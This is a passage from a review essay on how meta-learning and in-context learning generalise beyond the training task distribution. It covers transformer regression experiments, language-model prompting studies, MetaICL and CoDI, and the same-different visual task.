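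$$x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, \qquad y_i = w \cdot x_i + \text{noise}$$

and has to predict y_k. Each x is a list of d random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and w · x multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The weights stay fixed, so the network has to find out about w from the sequence.

This makes the transformer a black-box meta-learner, with the pairs as the support set and the last x as the query. Training is ordinary ERM, with whole sequences as training examples. Because the network predicts every y in a sequence, it is trained on support sets of all lengths.

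### The best predictor for a given set of tasks

Suppose a learner knew exactly how often each rule occurs in training. After a few pairs, Bayes' theorem would give every rule a new probability, higher for rules that fit the pairs. Under squared error the best prediction is then the average of the rules' answers, weighted by these probabilities. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build their theory on this ideal predictor. If f is the true rule, D the pairs seen so far and M any other predictor, the average error splits into two parts:

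$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-M)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\big]$$

The first part, the Bayes gap, is the distance between the network and the ideal predictor. The second part is the uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the pairs, which no network can remove. Wakayama and Suzuki prove for a simplified transformer that their bound on the Bayes gap shrinks as the number of training sequences grows.

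Better training on the same tasks therefore moves a meta-learner towards the ideal predictor for those tasks, and this predictor cannot leave their range. A rule that never occurs in training has probability zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. If training contains M rules, all equally common, and the noise has variance σ², the ideal estimate is

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

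In the earlier example, the training slopes are 1 and 3 and the new line has slope 11. With ten pairs, a mean square of 1 for x, and σ² = 0.25, the squared errors add up to 640 for slope 3 and 1,000 for slope 1, ignoring noise in the pairs. Slope 3 is then e⁷²⁰ times as probable as slope 1, so this memorising predictor gives slope 3 a probability of almost 1.

If the training slopes come from a standard normal distribution instead, a slope of 11 is extremely unlikely but possible. The ideal predictor is then ridge regression, which is least squares with a small pull towards zero:

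$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here the rows of X are the inputs and y lists the outputs. On the same ten pairs, ridge regression gives 110/10.25 ≈ 10.7. Each predictor is ideal for its own training distribution, but only ridge regression is useful on the new line. On this account, a meta-learner trained on a limited set of rules can succeed outside that set only if it falls short of the ideal predictor for its training distribution.

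### How many rules it takes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer learns to resemble. The researchers drew M rules in 8 dimensions from a standard normal distribution and trained an 8-layer transformer on sequences of up to 16 pairs that used only those rules. They then tested it on the training rules and on fresh rules from the same distribution. No predictor can beat the memorising one on the training rules, or ridge regression on the fresh ones.

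With up to about 64 rules, the network matched the memorising predictor and did badly on fresh rules. With more rules, it did better on fresh rules than the memorising predictor, and its error on the training rules rose above the achievable minimum. To find where the behaviour changes permanently, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of rules fixed and gave the network more sequences per rule. The extra data moved its predictions away from ridge regression with up to 16,384 rules, and closer to it with 32,768 or more. The change fell between these two figures whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps.

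At that point the network has seen each rule in about 3,900 sequences (128 million sequences across 32,768 rules), so too little data per rule can hardly explain why it does not memorise. Blurred memory does not explain its performance on fresh rules either. Raventós and colleagues compared the network with a predictor that replaces each memorised rule with a small cloud of similar rules. The network did better on fresh rules, even when they chose the cloud width that worked best on those rules.

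The number of rules required also grows slowly with the dimension. It was roughly 2¹⁴ in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, whereas a predictor that memorised rules would need to cover a space that grows exponentially with the dimension. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the number of rules required but made the predictions worse.

These tests are in-distribution by Setlur and colleagues' definition, though, because the new rules come from the same normal distribution as the training rules. The experiment shows that a transformer trained on a finite sample of rules can generalise to the distribution they were drawn from.

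### Why the general solution can come first

The memorising predictor has the lower training error, so it is puzzling that training arrives at anything else. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain this for a simpler problem than regression. Each document consists of random words from one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for the K words of the vocabulary. The network has to predict the next word. For a topic it has never met, the best rule is to add one to each word's count so far:

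$$P(\text{next word is } a) = \frac{\text{count of } a + 1}{t + K}$$

where t is the number of words read. With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that has appeared 9 times in 68 gets a probability of 10%. A learner that finds this rule from data has about K² numbers to estimate, however many topics there are. The memorising predictor instead needs the D(K − 1) probabilities of all the topics. For 32 words and 512 topics that makes about 1,000 numbers against 16,000, so the general rule takes less data to learn.

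Cagnetta and Christensen trained a one-layer transformer on this case with documents of 128 words. At first its error fell on both known and new topics, but with more documents it kept falling on known topics and rose again on new ones. They derive that the memorising predictor's remaining excess error is about DK/(2NT) for N documents of T words, and the trained transformers followed this scale. They also argue that a sufficiently flexible network must end up memorising with unlimited data and training time.

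That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the regression results. In a smaller network, Raventós and colleagues did see the same reversal when there were few rules, with the predictions approaching ridge regression and later moving away from it. But with more than 1,024 rules, no reversal came within two million training steps. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two by distinguishing two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Beyond the first, the network can still memorise the tasks, but more slowly than it learns the general solution. The second is probably a limit on how many tasks the network can store and retrieve, and a network beyond it would have no memorising solution to return to. Consistent with this explanation, making the small network of Raventós and colleagues wider or deeper raised its threshold, although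 widening the larger network did not.

A model that cannot memorize a list of training tasks should need few of them. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* studies a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, and proves that pretraining on a small number of independent tasks is enough for the model to come close to optimally tuned ridge regression.

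### Rules from part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left out a whole region of rules instead of sampling a small number from the full set. Each rule is a vector of 10 numbers with length 1, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere in 10 dimensions. The training rules come only from a cap, the region within an angle φ of one pole, which covers half the sphere at φ = 90° and all of it at φ = 180°. The researchers trained a 10-layer transformer on each of 12 caps, from 15° to 180°, with 50 pairs per sequence, and tested each transformer on narrow bands of rules at every angle δ from the pole. Bands with δ above φ are outside the training range.

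The ideal predictor for a cap can do no better on such a rule than choose the nearest rule in the cap, which is δ − φ away. (With few pairs it averages several rules, but with 50 precise ones almost all the probability is on the best fit.) Since x has independent standard normal entries, the expected squared error between two rules is their squared distance, and for two rules of length 1 this is

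$$\|w - \hat w\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\delta - \varphi)$$

Always predicting zero gives an expected squared error of 1, so the nearest rule does better only if it lies within 60° of the true rule. The table applies this comparison to a rule at δ = 175°, almost opposite the pole.

| Half-angle φ of the training cap | Share of the sphere in the cap | Error of the nearest rule in the cap | Error of always answering zero |
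|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 6% | 2.85 | 1 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.83 | 1 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.85 | 1 |
| 135° | 99% | 0.47 | 1 |

For caps up to about 120°, Goddard and colleagues' networks did well only on rules from the cap they were trained on. Above 120°, they did about equally well at every angle, including angles outside that cap. Adding noise with variance 0.25 to the training and test outputs moved the transition to about 135°.

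These networks therefore beat the ideal predictor for their training distribution, and Goddard and colleagues find that they already do so at δ = 175° for caps of 45° and larger. Beating that predictor shows little when the cap is small. The nearest rule in a 45° cap has an error of 3.29, so a network can beat it and still do worse than one that always answers zero. The result is much more meaningful above the transition, where the network's error is close to zero and the nearest rule's is not.

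The networks can beat the ideal predictor outside the cap because that predictor is ideal only on average over the training rules. Predictions outside the cap don't affect the training error, so a network that falls slightly short of the ideal in training may do much better or much worse there. The solution Goddard and colleagues found above the transition resembles ordinary least squares, which chooses the rule with the smallest squared error on the pairs and makes no assumption about where the rule lies. In 10 dimensions, 10 noise-free pairs determine the rule. Knowing the cap can therefore lower the error only on the first few of the 50 predictions in a sequence, and when the cap excludes only 6% of rules, a network gains little in training from learning it. With noise, this knowledge helps with more of the predictions, which may be why the transition then occurs at a wider cap.

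The share of the sphere that the cap covers does not fully explain the transition, however. Goddard and colleagues also found the transition near 120° in 3 dimensions, where such a cap leaves out 25% of the sphere. It stayed near 120° in networks of two, three and ten layers.

### What a general solution costs

Below the transition, the networks did better than least squares on rules from their own cap when they had few pairs. The gain could be large for a 15° cap. A predictor that ignores the pairs and always uses the rule at the pole has an error of at most 2 − 2cos 15° ≈ 0.07 on any rule in the cap. Least squares cannot determine the rule from five pairs in 10 dimensions. If it picks the shortest rule that fits, it recovers on average half of the true rule's squared length, so its average error is 0.5.

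Above the transition, the networks performed about as well as least squares and no longer had this advantage. They were slightly worse with long contexts because their error, unlike that of least squares, did not reach exactly zero after 10 pairs. Among the narrowest specialists, the network trained on the 15° cap was also worse than least squares on long contexts, even for rules from its cap.

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (Magen and Vardi, 2025) considers tasks that each involve separating two clouds of points in d dimensions, where the separating directions for all tasks lie in a shared subspace of k dimensions. It proves that a simplified transformer, after training on enough tasks, needs a number of examples proportional to k for a new task, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a learner that starts from scratch needs a number proportional to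 d. With k = 10 and d = 1,000, the transformer needs roughly a hundredth as many examples. The theorem allows the signal strength to change at test time, but the new task's separating direction must still lie in the shared subspace.

### Number of tasks against range of tasks

Goddard and colleagues also varied both kinds of diversity together. They combined the 12 caps with 10 numbers of training rules, from 4 to 2,048, and trained each combination four times, 480 networks in all. They divided each error by the largest possible one and counted a result below 0.01 as good. For rules opposite the pole the largest possible error is 4, so a good network had an error below 0.04. There were three regimes:

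- With few rules, the networks fitted the training rules but failed on all others, including new rules from the same cap.
- With many rules from a narrow cap, they handled new rules from the cap and failed outside it.
- With many rules from a wide cap, they handled rules from the whole sphere.

The boundary of the third regime ran diagonally across the map, so training on more rules seems to make up for a somewhat narrower cap, and a wider cap for fewer rules. But with the narrowest caps, even 2,048 rules did not help on rules outside the cap, just as more photographs did not teach CLIP to recognise drawings.

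A cap of 45° or more was enough for networks trained only on rules of length 1 to handle shorter rules from the same angles too. These shorter rules are scaled-down versions of rules in the training cap, so only their length was new.

### Theories of which rules are within reach

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation of such results, again for a single layer of linear attention. In that model, the prediction for a new input x after n pairs is

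$$\hat y = x^\top W c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

where W is a matrix that training determines. With many pairs, c comes close to the true rule w, because the entries of the inputs are independent. The network then effectively answers with the rule Ww. Training makes W keep the directions in which training rules lie and delete the others, which is useful because in those directions c contains only random error.

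Suppose the training rules come from two separate subspaces of 5 dimensions each. W then keeps all 10 dimensions, so the network also handles rules that mix the two subspaces, although no such rule ever occurred in training. If the test rules tilt out of these 10 dimensions by an angle θ, W deletes the part that sticks out. Kwon and colleagues prove that for q training dimensions the error becomes

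$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

At θ = 30° the network loses a quarter of the signal, and at 90° it loses all of it and does no better than always answering zero. More pairs do not help. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, a small GPT-2 network, which is a full transformer, behaved the same way. They conclude that in-context learning appears to generalize beyond the training distribution when the test rules lie within the span of the training rules, meaning all the rules that can be made by scaling and adding them.

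This account does not explain the transition at 120°. Even a 15° cap contains rules that span all 10 dimensions, so by this criterion every network of Goddard and colleagues should have succeeded with enough pairs. Linear attention also could not fail the way those networks did. In the formula above, reversing the sign of every y reverses the sign of the answer, so the model is equally accurate at both poles. The failures of networks trained on narrow caps must come from the non-linear parts of a full transformer, which can store the fact that the rule always points to one side in training.

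With a limited number of pairs and tasks, it also matters how strongly training covers each direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive an exact formula for the error of linear attention when training and test rules have different distributions. A simplified version of the term that measures the mismatch is

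$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\, C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

where the matrices C describe how much the rules vary in each direction. Suppose that in two dimensions the training rules have variance 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. If the test rules vary in the same way, the measure is 1. If all their variance, 2, is in the first direction, it is 0.56, and if it is all in the second, it is 5. A test can thus be easier than the training distribution as well as harder.

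The full measure of Letey and colleagues also accounts for the limited data. It ranked many test distributions in almost the same order as the errors of a two-layer non-linear transformer did (a correlation of 0.99, against 0.96 for the simplified version). The formula also shows that additional training tasks can raise the error when the test rules lie in directions that are weak in training. With few training tasks, it can even be better to train on rules that are more concentrated in the main directions than the test rules are.

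*Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) likewise finds an error term that grows as the training and test tasks differ more in structure.

### How far linear rules carry

All these networks were trained and tested on one kind of task. A rule outside the cap is still a list of 10 numbers that multiply the inputs, and least squares finds any such list without meta-learning. The networks could learn rules from the rest of the sphere because one simple method works for the whole family of tasks, and training on a large part of the family led them to it. In the sine-wave experiments, moving to larger amplitudes was a similar step, but new frequencies changed the structure of the task, and adaptation got worse.

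Some experiments go a little beyond linear rules. Goddard and colleagues found a transition near 135° when the network had to predict a yes-or-no label instead of a number. When they used tiny neural networks with 12 weights as the hidden rules, the transition came near 60° if all 12 weights formed a single point on a sphere, and near 135° if each layer's weights formed a point on a separate sphere. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks on cosine curves and on polynomials. Networks trained on multiples of three separate curves also predicted mixtures of the three, but networks trained on multiples of one curve did worse as the test function included more of another curve. In all these tests, the hidden function had new parameters but a form that training had covered.

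Other shifts are harder. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed, even after varied training, on rules at right angles to all the training rules and on changes in how the labels depend on the data. When Goddard and colleagues restricted the training inputs, rather than the rules, to a cap, they found a less clear transition at about 105°. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer whose inputs come from a fixed set of directions. If the test inputs are at right angles to all of those directions, its predictions are no better than random guessing, even though the distribution of rules has not changed. Least squares would be unaffected. The network has learned to find the earlier inputs that match the query, which it can do only for inputs of a familiar kind.

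Richer families of tasks are also harder to learn. In *Transformer-Based In-Context Score Operator Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate new samples from a distribution after reading a few examples of it. One term in their error bound shrinks only with the number of training tasks, not with the amount of data per task. The method worked well on simple families and had modest success on out-of-distribution tasks in fluid simulations, but it got worse as the tasks became more complex.

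For linear rules, the angle between two tasks is a natural measure of how much they differ, and an experimenter can choose exactly which angles to leave out. Goddard and colleagues note that it is less clear how to measure similarity in more general problems. According to Raventós and colleagues, it is not even clear how to divide a language model's training text into tasks, so nobody yet knows which side of such a threshold a real language model is on.

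## Language models that pick up a task from the prompt

In the regression experiments, researchers built every training sequence as a task, with examples followed by a query. Large language models train mainly on ordinary text to predict the next word, yet they can pick up a task from examples in their input. This is the strongest objection to Peng's claim that a deep model must become part of a meta-learning framework to gain this ability.

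The best-known early case is GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it prompts that typically contained 10 to 100 examples of a task and let it continue the text, without changing its weights. It got all the two-digit additions right and 80.2% of the three-digit ones, but about 25% with four digits and 10% with five. Memorised answers explain very little of this accuracy, because a search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit sums found only 17.

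Brown and colleagues also made up word puzzles that were unlikely to occur in the training text. The table gives the percentage of words that GPT-3 recovered correctly.

| Puzzle | Instruction only | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove characters inserted between the letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last two letters | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
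| Reverse a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" took the steep rise in the first three rows as a sign that the model learns these tasks from the prompt. But reversing a word is no more complicated than the other puzzles, and 100 examples did not help the model do it. GPT-3 reads text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, so any puzzle about single letters is unusually hard for it.

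Examples in a prompt can teach a language model a new task or indicate which of many familiar tasks the user wants. Brown and colleagues call pretraining the outer loop of meta-learning and in-context learning the inner loop, but they leave open whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or recognizes a familiar one. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) also distinguishes learning a new task from recovering one that occurred in training.

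### Ordinary text as a source of tasks

Predicting text may already train a model to adapt, because continuing a document well requires inferring what kind of document it is. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory on this observation. It assumes that the source of each document first picks a hidden concept, such as "short biography", and then generates words according to it. A well-trained network therefore averages the predictions of all the concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt, much as the ideal predictor for linear rules does.

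A prompt might read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Biographies aren't written like this, since after a nationality they would probably go on to an occupation. But the examples are still evidence for the concept that links names to nationalities. After n examples, the odds of a wrong concept against the right one shrink roughly like e^(−cn), where c is a constant. With c = 0.5, ten examples reduce those odds by a factor of about 150. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions become as good as possible with many examples, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the confusion caused by the unnatural joins between examples.

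The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those behind the training documents. To test what happens otherwise, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. With 64 examples in the prompt, a 4-layer network reached 60.2% accuracy and a 16-layer network reached 84.7%. A network trained on only one concept gained nothing from the examples, and prompts based on five new random concepts also failed. On this account, pretraining is meta-learning with documents as tasks, and like deliberate meta-learning, it does not extend to tasks too unlike those in training.

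In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the features of text that produce the ability to learn a task from the prompt. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by one to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. The test used two new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the network could learn the labels only from the examples in the sequence.

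In-context learning appeared when the same character tended to occur several times within a sequence and when there were many characters, each rare. Words in text behave similarly, since a rare name that occurs once in an article will probably occur again. Giving each character several possible labels also helped. Most networks that relied on the context were poor at remembering labels, but a network could both use the context and remember labels when character frequencies were about as uneven as word frequencies in natural languages.

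Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, did not learn from context on the same data. But in experiments by Xie and colleagues, a recurrent network reached 95.8% accuracy and beat the transformers, so the effect of the architecture depends on the data.

If ordinary pretraining counts as meta-learning, Peng's claim holds only in a weak form. A model may still need experience with many tasks, but nobody has to design a training procedure around them.

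### Matching instead of learning

A network could pass Chan and colleagues' test by finding the earlier character that looks most like the query and copying its label. This skill is useful but doesn't require learning a new rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that much of what looks like learning new tasks is retrieval of this kind.

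They first trained a small GPT-2 network on one family of functions of 20 inputs, such as linear ones, and then gave it examples from another family, such as functions of the squared inputs. Its error approached that of a model from the training family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. A network trained on linear functions thus made predictions as if the new examples came from a linear function. Training on more varied functions from the same family did not help, whereas Goddard and colleagues found that such variety was enough for networks to handle new rules within a family.

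A common argument for real learning is that language models can sort reviews into "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative". Wang and colleagues imitated this with labels whose position in a long list was

$$\lfloor 0.4\, w \cdot x \rfloor + s$$

The rule w and the shift s stayed the same within a sequence and changed between sequences. The network had to estimate w, work out which earlier inputs belonged to the same class as the query, and copy their label. Of three networks, only the one trained on the widest range of shifts could handle unseen labels. When the underlying function was quadratic instead of linear, all three failed, even though the correct label was in the prompt.

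They also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024. They picked random words and assigned each to one of ten label words using a random linear rule on the model's internal word vectors. The model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was much higher when the prompt instead repeated the same ten word pairs 20 times, so that the model only had to look up the answer. A GPT-2 network trained on the first task solved it, so the task is learnable. The test is odd, though, because the labels would look arbitrary to a human reader. Failing to find such a rule is weak evidence about how a model handles new tasks that a person could describe.

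Altered versions of familiar tasks are closer to what users ask for. In one such task, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B examples in which the answer, such as an antonym, was spelled backwards. The model more often reversed the query word than its antonym. They suggest that it did so because reversing a given word is more common than reversing its antonym, though both are rare.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) invented a variant of differentiation called "derivatoids". The derivatoid of 3x² is 5x⁴, where calculus gives 6x, and products of functions have their own rule. The tests combined kinds of function that had not occurred together in the examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, did about as well on these as on familiar combinations, which is hard to explain by lookup alone.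 But the score measured how much the output's text overlapped with the correct answer, so a partly wrong formula still earned credit.

### In-context learning against fine-tuning

Lampinen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning, the other way to adapt a language model, on the same data. One dataset, from earlier work, contains sentences about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. During fine-tuning, some of the names always came before their descriptions. The test gave the model a description and asked it to choose the right name from four.

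Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt. When it was fine-tuned on the dataset instead, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model favoured names that had followed descriptions in other training sentences, which were wrong here. Fine-tuning had taught it to produce the tested descriptions after the correct names, but not to produce those names after the descriptions.

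The advantage of in-context learning was smaller for reversing comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense lowered accuracy considerably. Lampinen and colleagues then built a larger set of invented facts about 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects. In-context learning was better overall, but barely better for categories with a single known fact. On some tests, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse in context than after fine-tuning.

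These results go against the pattern reported for meta-learners, where methods that adapt by optimisation usually handle out-of-distribution tasks better than methods that only read the examples. But the tasks here were different in kind, because reversing a statement or combining two facts is a familiar operation and only the facts were new. The comparison is therefore evidence that prompts work better than optimisation for using new information, but weaker evidence about learning new kinds of task.

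In-context learning and fine-tuning also work well together. Lampinen and colleagues put the fine-tuning data in a model's prompt, had the model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from it, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set came close to in-context learning and often beat it.

### MetaICL

If pretraining produces in-context learning as a by-product, training for it directly might improve it. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *MetaICL* on GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights. At each step they drew one training task, put 16 of its examples and a further input into a single sequence, and trained the model to produce the output for that input. They used 142 English datasets in all, and none of the test tasks appeared in training.

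Their best version estimates how likely the input is given each possible label, and picks the label that makes the input most likely. The first three columns of scores below use this version. The pooled column is an important control, because its model trained on the same tasks but without examples in its input.

| Training tasks → test tasks | No extra training, 16 examples | Pooled training, no examples | MetaICL, 16 examples | Fine-tuning on 16 examples |
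|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 43.1 | 38.8 | 49.1 | 46.4 |
| Other tasks → judging whether one sentence follows from another | 39.9 | 36.8 | 54.6 | 44.3 |
| Other tasks → recognising paraphrases | 45.4 | 35.1 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Other tasks → question answering | 40.8 | 36.4 | 41.9 | 41.8 |

MetaICL beat both the original model and pooled training in all four rows, but only slightly on question answering. Meta-training also helped fine-tuning. On the small datasets, a model fine-tuned after meta-training scored 52.0, compared with 46.4 for one fine-tuned without it.

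The choice of training tasks also mattered. The version that predicts labels directly scored 45.6 on the small datasets after training on 13 tasks of many kinds, and 38.8 after training on 13 text classification tasks. But a larger model could make up for the lack of meta-training. GPT-J, which has about eight times as many weights, scored 48.6 on the small datasets without meta-training and 47.0 on question answering, beating MetaICL there.

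### CoDI

A more recent method, CoDI, tries to replace matching with explicit rules. A different team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), presents it in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. CoDI divides the work between two copies of a language model. One copy, the inducer, reads three examples and writes a rule, a procedure of three to six steps and a note on when they apply. It does not receive the query, so it cannot look for the most similar example. The other copy, the executor, receives this text and the query and gives the answer.

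Training starts with example strategies written by Gemini-3-flash and goes on to reinforcement learning across many tasks. Only the inducer's weights change. For each task it writes eight strategies, and each earns a reward according to how well the executor does with it. If a is the executor's accuracy, b its running average on that task and c its confidence in the answer (from 0 to 1), the reward is

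$$R = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\ln(1 + 10|g|)\,\Big(1 + \frac{c}{2}\Big), \qquad g = \frac{a-b}{\max\big(b^{\alpha}(1-b)^{1-\alpha},\; 0.05\big)}$$

with α = 0.7 for gains and 0.3 for losses. If a strategy raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75, then g = 0.5, and a confidence of 0.8 gives a reward of about 2.5.

In one test question, the model had to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. All three examples had the answer "yes". Without CoDI, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, copied this answer from the most similar example. With CoDI, it tracked the coordinates, ended at (2, 2) and correctly answered "no". The rule cannot have come from the examples alone, because "always answer yes" fits them just as well, so the model must also have relied on the wording of the question and its pretraining.

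The main test uses BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models. The table gives accuracy in per cent with three examples in the prompt. The first column of scores covers new questions from the training tasks, and the second covers tasks left out of CoDI's training.

| Model | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answering directly | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, writing a rule first | 30.0 | 38.3 |
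| Qwen3-4B after MetaICL training | 32.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after CoDI training, answering directly | 41.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B after CoDI training, writing a rule first | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5, answering directly | 80.3 | 73.7 |
| Gemini-3-flash, answering directly | 84.7 | 84.0 |

CoDI gained 35 points on the training tasks and about 10 on the held-out ones. Without the training, writing a rule made the model worse on held-out tasks, so the gain comes from learning to write useful rules. Most of the gain also depends on writing the rule at test time, since the trained model gained only two points on held-out tasks when it answered directly. With two other small models, the gains on held-out tasks were 11 and 4 points.

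The comparison with MetaICL is less convincing. MetaICL training seems to have damaged Qwen3-4B's general abilities, lowering its score on a separate mathematics test from 63.1% to 16.8%, whereas Min and colleagues found clear benefits on GPT-2. The paper also reports that CoDI beats GPT-5 and Gemini-3-flash by 15 points on one "out-of-distribution" kind of task, but lists that task among its training tasks.

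The held-out tasks here come from the same collection as the training tasks, and the untrained model scored higher on them than on the training tasks. BIG-Bench was also public well before Qwen3-4B appeared, so the model's pretraining data may have included some of these tasks. Only newly invented tasks, such as the ARC puzzles, can largely rule this out.

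## Same-or-different pictures and invented languages: ordinary training against meta-learning

When small networks learn invented problems from scratch, the experimenter knows everything they have trained on, so hidden overlap with the test is not a concern. Researchers have used such networks to compare ordinary training with meta-learning on two problems that critics of neural networks have long cited: judging whether two shapes are the same, and following instructions that combine known words in new ways.

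### Two shapes, same or different

In the same-different problem, a network has to decide whether two shapes in a picture are identical apart from their position. Neither shape gives the answer on its own. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports that convolutional networks solved such tasks by rote memorisation. Larger networks later did well, but only on test pictures drawn by the same program as the training pictures.

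Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, argued that a network that had learned the same-different relation should recognise it in other kinds of shape. They took ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on 28,000 pictures of randomly drawn outlines, and tested them on nine new versions of the problem. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random "same" picture a higher "same" score than a random "different" picture. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1.

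The networks scored above 0.9 on new pictures of the same kind they were trained on. ResNet-50 scored at least 0.8 on polygons that looked much like the training outlines, but 0.7 or less when the shapes were coloured or filled, or were arrows or bent lines. Puebla and Bowers then trained on nine of the ten versions and tested on the one left out. This helped, but no network got above 0.7 on the bent lines. Even after training on all ten versions, the networks did poorly on three of four further ones. One of these differed from the bent lines only by an extra horizontal stroke in each shape.

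Puebla told Nautilus that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the same-different problem by themselves, and doubted that more data or cleverer training would help. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, tried one such training method, MAML. Their networks had two, four or six convolutional layers and no pretraining. For each of the ten versions of the problem, they made 1,000 training tasks, each with a support set of four to ten labelled pictures and a query set of three. Control networks of the same design trained on the same pictures, pooled into one ordinary dataset.

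Unlike the sine-wave tasks, these tasks all follow the same rule, so one fixed function could solve them all. Gupta and colleagues therefore used meta-learning mainly to change which function training finds, rather than to teach adaptation. They suggest that sameness always helps a network generalize from the support pictures to the query pictures, while the angles of particular shapes rarely help.

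The six-layer network was almost perfect on new pictures after meta-training on all ten versions. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the meta-training ten times, leaving out a different version each time. The table compares these results with those of their ordinary networks, which were trained on every version, and those of Puebla and Bowers's ResNet-152, which was trained without the tested version.

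| Version | Small networks, ordinary training, version included (accuracy) | Six-layer network, meta-training, version left out (accuracy) | ResNet-152, ordinary training, version left out (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, regular, open, filled or thick-lined polygons | about 50% | about 95% or more | above 0.7 |
| Randomly coloured polygons | about 50% | about 95% or more | 0.7 or less |
| Polygons against scrambled copies | 99% with two layers | below 95% | 0.7 or less |
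| Arrows | about 50% | below 95% | 0.7 or less |
| Bent lines | 80% with two layers | lowest of all, but above 50% | 0.7 or less |

Meta-learning clearly succeeded here on versions outside the training distribution, but the comparison with ordinary training has two weaknesses. First, the small control networks mostly failed even on the versions they had trained on, so they could not show how well ordinary training generalises. ResNets do learn those versions by ordinary training, so the failure may come from the networks' size or the settings. Second, Gupta and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for ordinary training than for MAML's outer loop.

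The ResNets are a better control in that respect, but they were given no labelled pictures of the held-out version. If the test tasks had the same form as the training tasks, the meta-trained network adapted to four to ten labelled examples of that version before it answered. Fine-tuning the ResNets on the same examples would have made the comparison fair.

Large pretrained vision transformers have also begun to generalise the same-different relation without meta-training. Gupta and colleagues cite *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) as part of the evidence for this.

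### Known words in new combinations

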